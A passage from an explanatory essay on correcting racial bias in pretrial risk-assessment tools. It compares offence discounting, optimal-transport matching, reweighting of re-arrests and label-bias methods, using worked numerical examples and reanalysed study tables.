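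The size of the gap depends on several assumptions. For the main results, the researchers set λ at 1, as if people with an arrest record had committed all of their group's estimated offences. Their estimates of λ were much lower, between 0.37 and 0.54 for men's drug and driving offences, and using estimated values made the gaps slightly smaller. ω cannot be estimated from public data, but varying it from 1 to 10 changed the results less than switching scales did. The researchers also applied national arrest rates to a single county, assumed that people reported their own offences honestly, and had to leave three items out of the VPRAI. For Hispanic people the gap stayed at or below about one point, but the victim survey had too few cases to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for White people.

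The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the study gives good reason to distrust a tool that looks fair only when people are matched on arrests. In the COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that recidivism rates differed by 12% to 19% between otherwise similar Black and White people, depending on the method. They consider biased arrests the likely cause, though not a proven one. Their estimate combines re-arrests of all kinds, so it cannot show how much to discount a prior arrest for any particular crime.

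### Discounting by type of offence

Zilka and colleagues recommend that developers account for unequal arrest rates, for instance by discounting arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest probably differs a lot between groups. The discount would be the same for everyone, so the tool would not need to know anybody's race, and two people with identical records would still get identical scores.

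Suppose a Black man has three drug arrests and one for robbery, while a White man has one of each. Counting every arrest equally gives totals of 4 and 2. If drug arrests count for half, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the difference falls from 2 to 1. The robbery arrests keep their full weight, as the evidence on violent crime suggests they should. Leaving out minor arrests altogether, as in Berk and Elzarka's first remedy, amounts to a 100% discount, while a partial discount keeps some of the information those arrests provide.

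The drawback is that the discount also applies to White defendants, whose drug arrests may be better evidence of offending, as in Mayson's example of trivial arrests in New Orleans. It corrects the average difference between groups only to the extent that their records contain different mixes of offences. The discount treats two men with the same four drug arrests alike, even if police watched one of them more closely.

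If developers halve the drug arrest counts before training the model, training will undo the discount, because a regression will double the weight on drug arrests and a decision tree will halve its cut-offs. If they halve the counts after training, the records may differ from those the model was trained on, as in Berk and Elzarka's trials. One way to avoid these problems is to combine the priors into a single total in which drug arrests count for half, and to train the model on that total without the separate counts.

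The discount is easier to apply to tools that add up points, though not always as a percentage. The Public Safety Assessment's scale for any new arrest gives one point for misdemeanour convictions, however many a person has, so cutting the number by 14% would not affect that point. The developers would have to stop counting drug possession towards it or reduce the item's weight. The VPRAI gives a point for a history of drug abuse, which Zilka and colleagues inferred from earlier drug convictions, so that item would be an obvious candidate for a discount.

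A mathematical result gives another reason to prefer discounts by offence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, considers a tool that counts risk markers, such as earlier arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them. Suppose two groups are equally violent, but heavier policing gives the peaceful members of one group more markers. At any cut-off, a flag will then be wrong more often in that group. Rescaling the scores does not help if it leaves everyone in the same order.

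Discounting Black defendants' total priors is a rescaling of this kind, equivalent to giving them a higher cut-off. It reduces false alarms but misses more of the people who will be violent. Discounting by offence can change how defendants rank. If drug arrests count half, a man with five ranks below a man with three robbery arrests, which should improve the forecasts if the drug arrests mostly reflect policing. Pollanen assumes that heavier policing adds no markers to the records of people who will be violent. If it adds some, the difference between the groups may be smaller.

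The right discount for each offence would also vary by place, since police may make many more arrests for drug possession in one city than in another. Zilka and colleagues want developers to check tools against local enforcement patterns, including differences between neighbourhoods. They used national surveys because they had no suitable local ones, and most cities wanting to set their own discounts would probably lack local data too.

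## Matching whole records across groups by optimal transport

A developer who discounts Black defendants' priors has to decide how large the discount should be. Richard Berk returned to the problem in 2021 with Arun Kuchibhotla and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen. They derive the discount from White defendants' records instead of choosing it themselves. They train the model only on White defendants, then replace each Black defendant's record with a similar one from the White population and score the replacement. They choose the replacements by optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little total change as possible.

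The method makes the forecasts for the two groups nearly identical. It would do this whether or not policing had distorted the records, so equal forecasts do not show that the correction is right.

### Matching ranks on one predictor

With a single predictor, optimal transport matches ranks. A Black defendant at the 70th percentile of priors among Black defendants receives the count at the 70th percentile among White defendants. In symbols,

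T(x) = Q_W(F_B(x)),

where F_B(x) is the share of Black defendants with x priors or fewer, and Q_W turns that share into the White count at the same rank.

Suppose there are five Black defendants, A to E, and five White defendants with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 priors. The table shows two ways of assigning the White defendants' counts to the Black defendants.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
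| Recorded priors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Matching ranks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Another map | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Both maps give the Black group exactly the White distribution. The second leaves A, B and C unchanged but removes all seven of D's priors, so D now ranks below people with much shorter records. Optimal transport avoids this by choosing the map with the smallest sum of squared changes, which is 24 for matching ranks and 58 for the second map. Without squaring, the two would tie, because the changes add up to 10 priors under either map.

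### Matching several predictors at once

Matching each predictor separately can leave combinations that never occur among White defendants. Suppose half the White defendants are 20 years old with one prior, and the other half are 40 with six. Half the Black defendants are also 20 and half are 40, but at each age half have one prior and half have six. Matching ages and priors separately changes nothing, because each already has the same distribution in both groups. A quarter of the Black defendants still enter the model as 20-year-olds with six priors, although no one in its training data has that combination.

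Joint transport matches whole records, so age, charges and priors stay consistent with one another. Berk and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old Black defendant with three robbery priors and a first arrest at 14. The method might assign this person the record of a 20-year-old White defendant with one robbery prior and a first arrest at 16.

In the invented example, a 20-year-old with six priors must become either a 20-year-old with one prior or a 40-year-old with six. The choice depends on the units, because the published algorithm adds up the squared differences across all predictors and has no step that rescales them. If age is in years, changing it by 20 years adds 400 to the sum and removing five priors adds 25, so the person stays 20 and loses five priors. If age is in decades, the same change in age adds only 4, so the person keeps all six priors and becomes 40. The model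 might score those two records very differently.

The method also makes some records worse. When age is measured in years, the 40-year-old Black defendants with one prior all end up with six priors. Optimal transport corrects the group's distribution but doesn't prevent an individual's record from getting longer.

Finding the best match requires comparing every Black record with every White one. Berk and colleagues' computer ran out of memory at 5,000 people from each group, so they used 4,000. They then trained random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, to estimate the replacement record for anyone outside that sample. The forests estimate each of the 21 predictors separately, so they can reintroduce some of the unfamiliar combinations that joint matching is meant to prevent.

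### Forecasts before and after transport

The trial again used 300,000 arraignments, but the model forecast only whether police would arrest the person for a violent crime within 21 months of release. The predictors were similar to those in the 2019 study but included gender. Berk and colleagues aimed to weight each missed violent re-arrest as heavily as eight false alarms.

After transport, the two groups had almost the same distributions of age, violent priors and age at first adult charge, three of the most important predictors. The next table compares the forecasts. Berk and colleagues did not publish prediction errors for Black defendants before transport.

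| | White defendants | Black defendants, recorded data | Black defendants, transported data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: violent arrest | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Violent re-arrests in the data | 7.5% | 11% | 7.5% |
| Prediction error, no-violence forecasts | 5% | – | 5% |
| Prediction error, violent forecasts | 85% | – | 86% |

White defendants' forecasts did not change, because the method alters neither their records nor the model. The share of Black defendants forecast as violent fell by about a quarter.

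The equal prediction errors are much less impressive than they look, because for this table Berk and colleagues transported the outcomes as well as the predictors, which removed about a third of the Black group's violent re-arrests from the data. They included the table for readers who judge fairness by comparing errors across groups, and warned that conclusions from it could mislead.

The transported forecasts classed 30% of Black defendants as violent and 70% as not violent. If Black defendants had been re-arrested for violence at the same rates as White defendants with the same forecasts, then by a rough calculation just under 8% would have had a violent re-arrest. The actual figure was 11%. The forecasts therefore understate Black defendants' risk of violent re-arrest and are less well calibrated. The extra re-arrests could come from heavier policing, more violence or both.

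### Prediction sets and their guarantee

An ordinary forecast does not show its uncertainty. A defendant whose estimated risk of violence is 51% gets the same label as one whose risk is 90%. Berk and colleagues therefore preferred conformal prediction sets, which list every outcome that cannot be confidently ruled out. Berk and Kuchibhotla had already used such sets, but they adjusted statistically for differences between the groups' predictors instead of using transport.

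The procedure holds back some White defendants whose outcomes are known. For each one, it measures the distance between the model's probability of violence and what happened, counting a violent re-arrest as 1 and anything else as 0. It then chooses a threshold that about 95% of these distances fall within. For a new defendant, the set includes each outcome whose distance is within the threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.7, three defendants would get these sets.

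| Model's probability of violence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance if there is no violent re-arrest | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Distance if there is a violent re-arrest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prediction set | No violence | Both | Violence |

A set contains both outcomes when neither is surprising enough to exclude. Berk and colleagues suggest that a magistrate could then postpone the decision until more information is available.

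The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome for at least 95% of new people from the same population. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, which is useful because boosting estimates them badly. Poor probabilities just produce more sets with both outcomes.

| Prediction set | White defendants | Black defendants, transported | Black defendants, random-forest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
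| No violence | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violence | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The last column matters most in practice, because a court would have to use the random forests for each new defendant. The model had forecast violence for 28% of White defendants, but only 3% got a set containing violence alone. Most of the violent forecasts were evidently too uncertain to rule out other outcomes.

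The guarantee also covers only the average over all defendants, not each kind of set. Even if every "violence" set were wrong, the errors would affect only 3% of White defendants, within the 5% the guarantee allows. A high average is also easy to reach, because sets with both outcomes are always right and predicting no violence for everybody would be right for 92.5% of White defendants. The threshold comes from White defendants' outcomes, so the guarantee holds for Black defendants only if people with transported records behave, and are arrested, like White people with the same records.

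In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that fairer decisions were associated more with sets of equal size than with equal coverage. They used a language model to approximate human judgements, so the result may not hold for magistrates. If it does, the small difference between 39% and 43% is encouraging.

### When equal ranks mean equal danger

If two groups enter the same model with the same distribution of records, they must get the same distribution of forecasts. This holds whatever made their original records differ, and even if a bad map was used to match them, such as the one that wiped out D's priors. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) proves that any transport map can be used to train a model that treats groups equally on average. The choice of map determines which individuals the model treats alike.

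Groups can have equal rates even when they are judged by different rules. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) describes an imaginary college that admits a random quarter of the applicants from one school and the quarter with the best grades from another. The admission rates are equal, but the other three quarters of applicants from the second school have no chance.

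The mapping is right if Black and White defendants of equal rank are equally dangerous. For every rank u,

P(crime | Black, rank u) = P(crime | White, rank u).

Averaging over all ranks gives the same overall rate of offending in both groups, so the condition cannot hold if those rates differ.

In the earlier example, two men behave identically, but police arrest the Black man twice as readily. White-training therefore forecasts four arrests for him and two for the White man. Transport removes this gap by changing the Black man's four earlier arrests to two, so the model forecasts two for both men.

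Now suppose that police arrest both groups for 1 in 10 offences and the Black group offends twice as much. The arrest records are the same as before, so we can't use them to tell the two cases apart, and transport again changes four arrests to two. This time the forecast is half what it should be.

The condition is especially doubtful for violent crime, the outcome in this trial. Victims' reports make it plausible that rates of offending really differ between racial groups, and the evidence on robbery and assault does not suggest that police arrest Black offenders more readily. The condition is more plausible for drug arrests, but Berk and colleagues had already dropped minor arrests.

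Transport also changes age. Black defendants in the study were somewhat younger on average, and younger people commit more violence. Heavier policing may bring more young Black people into court, but it doesn't make their recorded ages wrong. Treating an 18-year-old as 20 in the forecast can therefore remove a real difference in risk. A developer could instead match priors only among people of the same age.

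Berk and colleagues set out a stricter version of the condition. The transported record must be the one the person would have had if White, and nothing unmeasured may influence both that record and later arrests. They describe two Black defendants, one with four priors and one with six. Having a relative in prison added five priors to the second defendant's record, so without the effects of race the first would still have four priors but the second would have one. Rank matching wrongly keeps them in their original order. Nobody can test the assumption, because nobody can observe the same person as both Black and White, and Berk and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most of the United States. They claim only that the tool's own forecasts are equal, not that its errors would be equal in a world where police treated everyone alike. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges a similar limit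 for another method, FAIM, which adjusts the observed data but does not undo harm from systematic measurement errors.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the assumption behind such methods "we're all equal". They show that if it is false, a method that equalizes outcomes can discriminate against the group that would have done better on accurate data. They also allow a moral reading, in which the groups differ but a decision should ignore differences that people could not control. That could justify transport even if Black defendants were at higher risk. The court would then have to understand that the score was not the best estimate of danger.

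### Earlier methods that change both groups' records

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues matched ranks before Berk and colleagues did. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), they "repair" one predictor at a time by moving every group to a shared distribution that lies between the groups' original ones. In their invented example, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with 750 hold the same rank within their groups, and both receive 625. Applied to the five defendants above, the method would give 5.5 priors to both D, who has seven, and the White defendant with four. It would therefore lengthen White defendants' records, which Berk and colleagues leave unchanged.

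Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which in one version moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value. The same idea would work with White records as the target. If λ were one half, D's seven priors would become 5.5 instead of four. This would suit a developer who thought policing explained about half the difference in records, though no one can determine the right fraction from arrest data.

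Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, handle combinations of predictors by adjusting them one after another. They rank a person's age among people of the same race, then rank the person's priors among people of the same race and similar adjusted age, and so on. They replace each original value with the value at the same rank in the whole population.

When defendants in the same group have the same value, the method ranks them at random. Suppose 60% of White defendants and 40% of Black defendants have no priors, and the groups are equally large, so 50% of all defendants have none. A White defendant with no priors gets a random rank between 0 and 60%. One time in six, that rank is above 50%, and the defendant's adjusted record shows at least one prior. Johndrow and Lum average each person's forecasts over many draws (50 by default) to reduce the effect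 of chance.

The method was tested on the Broward County data that ProPublica collected. One random forest was trained on the original records and another on the adjusted records, and neither used race as a predictor.

| | Original records | Adjusted records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 24% | 18% |
| False positive rate, White defendants | 13% | 22% |
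| False positive rate, Hispanic defendants | 12% | 19% |
| Prediction error, high-risk forecasts, Black defendants | 29% | 25% |
| Prediction error, high-risk forecasts, White defendants | 33% | 37% |

The adjustment barely changed overall accuracy. It brought the false positive rates closer together, partly by raising them for White and Hispanic defendants. High-risk forecasts also became less equally reliable across groups. Johndrow and Lum regard re-arrest as too biased a measure to settle whether these changes are errors. They argue that one should assume the groups do not differ in re-offending unless there is good evidence that they do.

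The order of the chain can change an individual's score. In *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) simulated a person with a score of 18% and mapped that person's two predictors onto another group. The score became 61% if the first predictor influenced the second, and 56% if the influence ran the other way. In real law-school data, however, the average difference between students' scores and their mapped scores was about 0.37 with either joint or sequential transport. Methods can therefore produce similar group averages but different scores for an individual.

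### Moving scores instead of records

Much of the recent work applies transport to the model's scores. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) moves every group's scores to a common distribution, chosen to change the original model as little as possible. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the theory to yes-or-no outcomes and counts, and uses transport maps to derive the most accurate equalized forecasts. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adapts the theory to causal definitions of fairness.

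*FairPOT* (2025) warns that moving one group's scores to fully match the other group's distribution can reduce accuracy, because someone in the disadvantaged group who will not have the outcome may end up with a higher score than someone in the other group who will. The paper proposes moving only some of the scores.

For a court, adjusting scores would be simpler than adjusting whole records. After white-training, a Black defendant at the 70th percentile of Black scores would receive the score at the 70th percentile of White scores. This would preserve the model's ranking of Black defendants, no defendant would be assigned a fictitious age, and the units of the predictors would no longer affect the match. Apart from ties, the same share of each group would score above any cut-off.

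Johndrow and Lum mention a similar idea, labelling the same percentage of each group as most risky. They prefer to adjust the records because several organizations could then build tools from the same data, and each tool's forecasts would be equal across groups. That advantage matters less when a city uses a single model. Adjusting the scores instead still depends on the assumption that people of equal rank within their groups are equally dangerous, but it makes the assumption easier to see.

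## Giving re-arrests less weight in training

The fourth remedy that Berk and Elzarka tried changes how developers train the model, whereas discounting priors and transporting records change the inputs to a finished model. Developers again train only on White defendants, but they give each case with a violent re-arrest less weight than the other cases. The model then forecasts violence less often for everyone.

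In other work, the two researchers had given Black defendants' violent re-arrests less weight than White defendants', which changed the results dramatically. Here they used the same weight for both groups and a White-only model, to avoid the complaint that they were treating the groups unequally. They expected Black defendants to benefit most because the model forecast violence for more of them. The reweighted model forecast violence for far fewer people, but it missed more than 90% of violent re-arrests, and Black defendants became twice as likely as White defendants to get a forecast of violence.

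### How the weight changes a forecast

Suppose there are only two outcomes, and 60 of 100 White defendants with the same record have a violent re-arrest. An ordinary model estimates the risk for anyone with that record at 60% and forecasts violence. If each violent re-arrest counts for half in training, those 60 cases carry a weight of 30, while the other 40 cases still carry a weight of 40. The model now estimates the risk at 30/70, or 43%, and forecasts no violence.

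In general, if the true risk is p and each violent re-arrest has weight w, the model learns a risk of

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This exceeds 0.5 only when wp is greater than 1 − p, which means that

p > 1 / (1 + w).

| Weight on violent re-arrests | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the model learns when the true risk is 60% | 60% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
| True risk needed for a forecast of violence | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

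Down-weighting therefore has the same effect as keeping the ordinary model and raising its cut-off, and it leaves defendants in the same order of risk. In practice this is only approximately true, because a boosted model has a limited number of trees and will use fewer of them to pick out violent cases if those cases count for less. Raising the cut-off directly would have been awkward in this study because boosting estimates probabilities badly.

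With three outcomes, the model multiplies the probability of a violent re-arrest by w, compares the result with the other two probabilities, and forecasts the outcome with the largest value. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of a violent re-arrest, a 35% chance of a non-violent one and a 25% chance of none. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 40 to 20, so the forecast changes from a violent re-arrest to a non-violent one.

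Choosing w also means choosing a cost ratio. A cut-off of 1/(1 + w) suits someone who thinks a false forecast of violence is 1/w times as bad as a missed violent re-arrest. Berk and Elzarka chose not to give rare outcomes more weight in their pooled model because that would have broken the officials' ratio of 1 to 1, but giving violent re-arrests less weight also breaks that ratio. Before the change, the model missed about 0.7 violent re-arrests for each false forecast of violence. Afterwards it missed 3.3 among White defendants and 2.5 among Black defendants. Berk and Kuchibhotla later used a ratio of 8 to 1 in the opposite direction, treating a missed violent re-arrest as 8 times as bad as a false forecast.

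### What happened in the trial

Berk and Elzarka report that the share of White defendants with a forecast of violence fell from 9% to 3%, and the share of Black defendants fell from 16% to 5%. They do not report the weight they used. The percentages below come from the counts in their confusion tables.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: no arrest | 59% | 56% | 54% | 51% |
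| Forecast: non-violent arrest | 32% | 42% | 30% | 44% |
| Forecast: violent arrest | 9.5% | 2.6% | 15.7% | 5.1% |
| Prediction error, violent forecasts | 82% | 76% | 80% | 79% |
| Violent re-arrests that the model caught | 23% | 9% | 28% | 9% |
| People with no new arrest whom the model forecast as violent | 7% | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The gap in violent forecasts shrank from 6.1 to 2.6 percentage points, and the researchers thought the result might be more politically acceptable. But a gap in percentage points has to shrink when a forecast becomes rare enough. If re-arrests had no weight in training, the model would forecast violence for nobody and there would be no gap.

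Black defendants had been 1.65 times as likely as White defendants to get a forecast of violence, and now they were 2.0 times as likely. A higher cut-off often increases this kind of ratio when one group has higher scores on average. For the same reason, the ratio of men to women is higher among people over 190 cm tall than among people over 175 cm.

It is debatable which comparison matters more, but the number of people wrongly labelled seems a better guide to harm than the ratio. For every 1,000 defendants in each group, about 105 Black and 70 White defendants no longer had a forecast of violence. This benefits Black defendants who would not have been violent. But it comes from forecasting violence less often, and the model became no better at telling which Black defendants were dangerous. Among Black defendants, it made about 10,200 fewer false forecasts of violence and 2,500 fewer correct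 ones, or roughly four fewer false forecasts for each violent re-arrest it no longer predicted.

Some of the change probably has another cause. Reducing the weight on violence should not turn a forecast of no arrest into one of a non-violent arrest, because it doesn't change the balance between those two outcomes. Yet forecasts of no arrest fell by about three points in both groups, so the researchers may have changed other weights or settings too. They also report that 58% of White defendants had a forecast of no arrest, but the three White percentages would then add up to 103%. The counts give 56%, so the groups differ by four points on this forecast, not seven.

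Berk and Elzarka make a more important mistake in their reason for trying the remedy. They write that 9% of White and 16% of Black defendants "were in fact re-arrested for a violent crime", but those are the shares that the model forecast as violent. The same tables imply actual rates of 7.3% and 11.3%, a gap of four points instead of seven.

The researchers wanted to bring these base rates closer together, because unequal base rates make some kinds of unfairness unavoidable. Using the same lower weight for both groups brings the rates closer only in percentage points. If each violent re-arrest counted as a third of one, the effective rates would be 2.6% and 4.1%. The difference would fall from 4.0 points to 1.5, but the ratio would rise slightly, from 1.54 to 1.59. This is because the weight multiplies the odds of violent re-arrest by the same factor in both groups, which leaves the ratio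 between their odds unchanged.

### Weighting by group to undo biased labels

Developers can also use weights to correct for errors in labels, the outcomes recorded for the training cases. If heavier policing has inflated Black defendants' re-arrests, a developer could train on both groups and give less weight to those re-arrests only. Computer scientists including Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders have worked on removing bias from training data since 2009. Later work explained when weighting can produce the same model that accurate labels would have.

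Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, imagine an advantaged group with accurate labels and a disadvantaged group in which some favourable labels have become unfavourable. For a risk tool, the favourable label is no re-arrest. Suppose that under equal policing 80% of each group would have no re-arrest, but heavier policing adds a re-arrest for a quarter of those people in the Black group. The data will then show re-arrest rates of 20% for White and 40% for Black defendants. The weight that makes the odds equal again is

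weight on Black re-arrests = (White re-arrests / White non-re-arrests) / (Black re-arrests / Black non-re-arrests).

Here the formula gives (20/80) / (40/60), or 0.375. Blum and Stangl raise the weight of the favourable labels instead, which has the same effect. For the violent re-arrest rates of 7.3% and 11.3% in the Philadelphia-like data, the formula gives 0.62.

They prove that such weights recover the best yes-or-no forecasts if the groups have equal true base rates and are equally predictable, the advantaged group's labels are accurate, and errors in the other group's labels occur at random, regardless of a person's predictors. The weight is easy to calculate only because the formula attributes the whole difference in recorded rates to bias. If Black defendants in the city really committed violent crimes more often after release, a weight of 0.62 would make the forecasts less accurate.

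The method also fails if the data have both wrong labels and missing people. In a version of Blum and Stangl's example, 800 people from the disadvantaged group want a loan, and 200 of them would repay it. Two thirds of the 600 who would default never enter the data, which leaves 200 of them. The lender then records half of the good borrowers as defaulters. The data contain 400 people, 100 of them with a favourable label. That is a quarter, the same as the true share, so comparing this group with an accurately recorded group would suggest that no correction is needed, even though half of the good borrowers have the wrong label.

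Bail data could easily have both faults, since they leave out detained people and policing may skew the re-arrests of the rest.

Blum and Stangl show that a different method can still work under this combination. Among people with favourable labels, the model must give the same share of each group a favourable forecast. One of their guarantees holds for any amount of bias if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and the best possible forecasts are wrong less than a quarter of the time. That guarantee would not cover the city Berk and Elzarka studied, where two thirds of the defendants were Black.

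### What the weights assume about policing

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a more general assumption. The true labels satisfy some chosen definition of fairness, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while departing from that definition by a certain amount. It follows that the right weights satisfy

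weight(x, y) × recorded share(y | x) = φ(x) × true share(y | x).

Among people with predictors x, the weighted labels then occur in their true proportions. The factor φ(x) changes only how much those people count in total. The earlier formula is the same calculation with a single weight, where φ(x) is wp + 1 − p.

If fairness means equal rates across groups, this assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of re-arrest by the same factor for everyone in a group. But suppose policing instead doubles each Black defendant's probability of re-arrest, and a developer chooses a weight of 0.44, which is right for low-risk people.

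| | Low-risk person | High-risk person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of re-arrest under equal policing | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded risk | 20% | 80% |
| Risk after weighting | 10% | 64% |

The correction works for the low-risk person but removes less than half of the other person's excess risk. To choose suitable weights, a developer must know how large the bias is and how it varies with people's records.

To find the weights, Jiang and Nachum train a model, compare the groups' forecasts, adjust the weights and train again, until the forecasts come close to the chosen definition of fairness. In one test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, they changed a random 20% of the training labels to the digit 2. An ordinary model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. But their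 method also needed the true frequency of the digit 2, 10%, which they knew from the true labels, and nobody knows the corresponding rate for crime.

They also tried the method on the COMPAS data. Requiring equal shares of positive forecasts cut their measure of the gap between groups from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31% to 35%. A simpler adjustment to the finished model's outputs reduced the gap about as much, with an error rate of 33%. These error rates again assume that recorded recidivism matches actual recidivism.

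Berk and Elzarka's weight requires no knowledge of policing, but it doesn't correct racial bias in the labels. They train their model only on White defendants, so the weight discounts only White defendants' re-arrests, which critics have the least reason to think are inflated.

### Whether arrests for violence are biased labels

Police data from 16 states in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* suggest that, if anything, police arrest Black people less readily for violence, which makes it harder to defend giving violent re-arrests less weight. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

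| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Much of this difference can come from where the crimes happen, as it does in Tennessee. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

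A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would probably understate the risk of assault in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black. Correcting this would mean giving re-arrests there more weight. Berk and Elzarka worked in a single city, and if it resembles Memphis or Nashville, weighting re-arrests for simple assault by race would correct little. They suspected that the recorded rate of Black violence might be too low, because police solve fewer crimes, even homicides, in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Witnesses there may fear for their safety, and a drive-by shooting is harder to solve than a killing by a partner.

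This evidence has serious limits. A national survey suggests that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to police in 2019, and the data omit the rest. Some of the arrests may be wrongful. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as White. Police were generally more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders when the victim was White, but the difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. It would be hard to choose one weight for violent arrests that suited all these cases. Still, none of this is a strong reason to give all violent arrests less weight.

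### How little bias it takes to change the conclusion

A developer can leave the labels uncorrected and ask how wrong they would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this by supposing that the data contain "hidden recidivists", people who commit a new offence but have no new arrest. For simplicity, they assume that no arrests are false and that all hidden recidivists are White. One can read the number of hidden recidivists as the amount by which the share of White offenders who escape arrest exceeds the share of Black offenders who do.

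In the COMPAS data, both groups would have the same rate of reoffending if 12% of White defendants were hidden recidivists. The last column below shows whether equal rates would remove the disparities in errors, assuming that COMPAS flagged hidden recidivists as often as known ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with hidden recidivists |
|---|---|---|---|
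| Reoffended | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 48% |
| Prediction error, higher-risk forecasts | 37% | 41% | 23% |

The gap in false positive rates grows. Northpointe's defence, that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, also no longer holds, because the label would be wrong much more often for Black defendants. The result depends on which White defendants reoffended without being re-arrested, but Fogliato and colleagues found that the disparities were larger than the recorded ones under most possibilities.

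Much smaller errors could undermine the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race. If 4% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, the tool might fail a standard statistical test of calibration, and at 7% it could fail however they were distributed across risk scores. In the worst case, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough for it to fail, if all had a score of 8.

Label bias can also make a sound tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated White people's risk of re-arrest. This could be because about 1,000 White people, or 6.9% of all the White people who reoffended, were not re-arrested. In that case the tool would be calibrated for reoffending, and adjusting it to match the arrests would widen the racial gap in scores for no good reason.

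In Berk and Elzarka's study, 11.3% of Black defendants and 7.3% of White defendants were re-arrested for violence. By the same reasoning, for bias to explain that difference, about 35% of White defendants who were violent after release would have to have escaped arrest, on top of whatever share of violent Black defendants did. That seems unlikely given the arrest rates for violent crime in the 16 states. For drug offences, a difference that large in the chance of arrest would be much less surprising.

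### Forecasting a different outcome

A developer who distrusts some arrests can stop forecasting them. In *Preventive Justice*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin (2021) considers two alternatives to forecasting arrests of every kind. A tool could forecast convictions, or it could forecast arrests or convictions for violent crime only. He prefers the second option because arrests for violent crime are less likely to depend on race than arrests for drug possession or, probably, most misdemeanours.

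He also gives a moral reason that would apply even if every arrest record were accurate. In the sentencing system he proposes, prisoners go free after the minimum term they deserve unless they pose a high risk of violence. He argues that a high risk of a misdemeanour or minor felony cannot justify keeping someone in prison longer, so a tool for that decision need not forecast minor crime.

Berk and Elzarka did nearly the opposite in their trial. They discounted violent re-arrests and left non-violent ones, including any for loitering or drugs, at full weight. But their general recommendation covers re-arrests for any "crimes thought to foster unfair forecasts", so a developer could discount drug re-arrests instead, which would fit the evidence on policing much better.

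Changing the outcome the tool predicts is usually better than giving the unwanted arrests no weight. Suppose that of 100 people with the same record, 10 have a violent re-arrest, 30 have a non-violent one and 60 have none. If non-violent re-arrests have no weight, those 30 people drop out of the data and the risk of violence appears to be 10 in 70, or 14%. If the outcome is whether someone has a violent re-arrest, all 100 people count and the risk is 10%.

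Slobogin cites several pretrial studies in which tools that forecast serious crime did not have the racial disparities that ProPublica found. That result is likely only where the groups have similar rates of serious re-arrest. In Berk and Elzarka's full data, 42% of White and 44% of Black defendants were re-arrested for any offense, but 7% and 11% were re-arrested for violence. Forecasting only violent re-arrests would probably have made the labels more trustworthy but the forecasts less equal between the groups. A city that wants to reduce label bias might therefore choose a different outcome to forecast than a city that wants similar forecasts for both groups.

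Counting convictions instead of arrests leaves out some arrests of innocent people. But Berk and Elzarka doubt that plea bargains show what people did, and they add that race may influence the bargaining. Convictions also miss offenders whom police never caught. If police arrest 20% of Black offenders and 10% of White offenders, and courts convict half of those arrested in each group, then 10% of Black offenders and 5% of White offenders are convicted, the same two-to-one ratio as for arrests.

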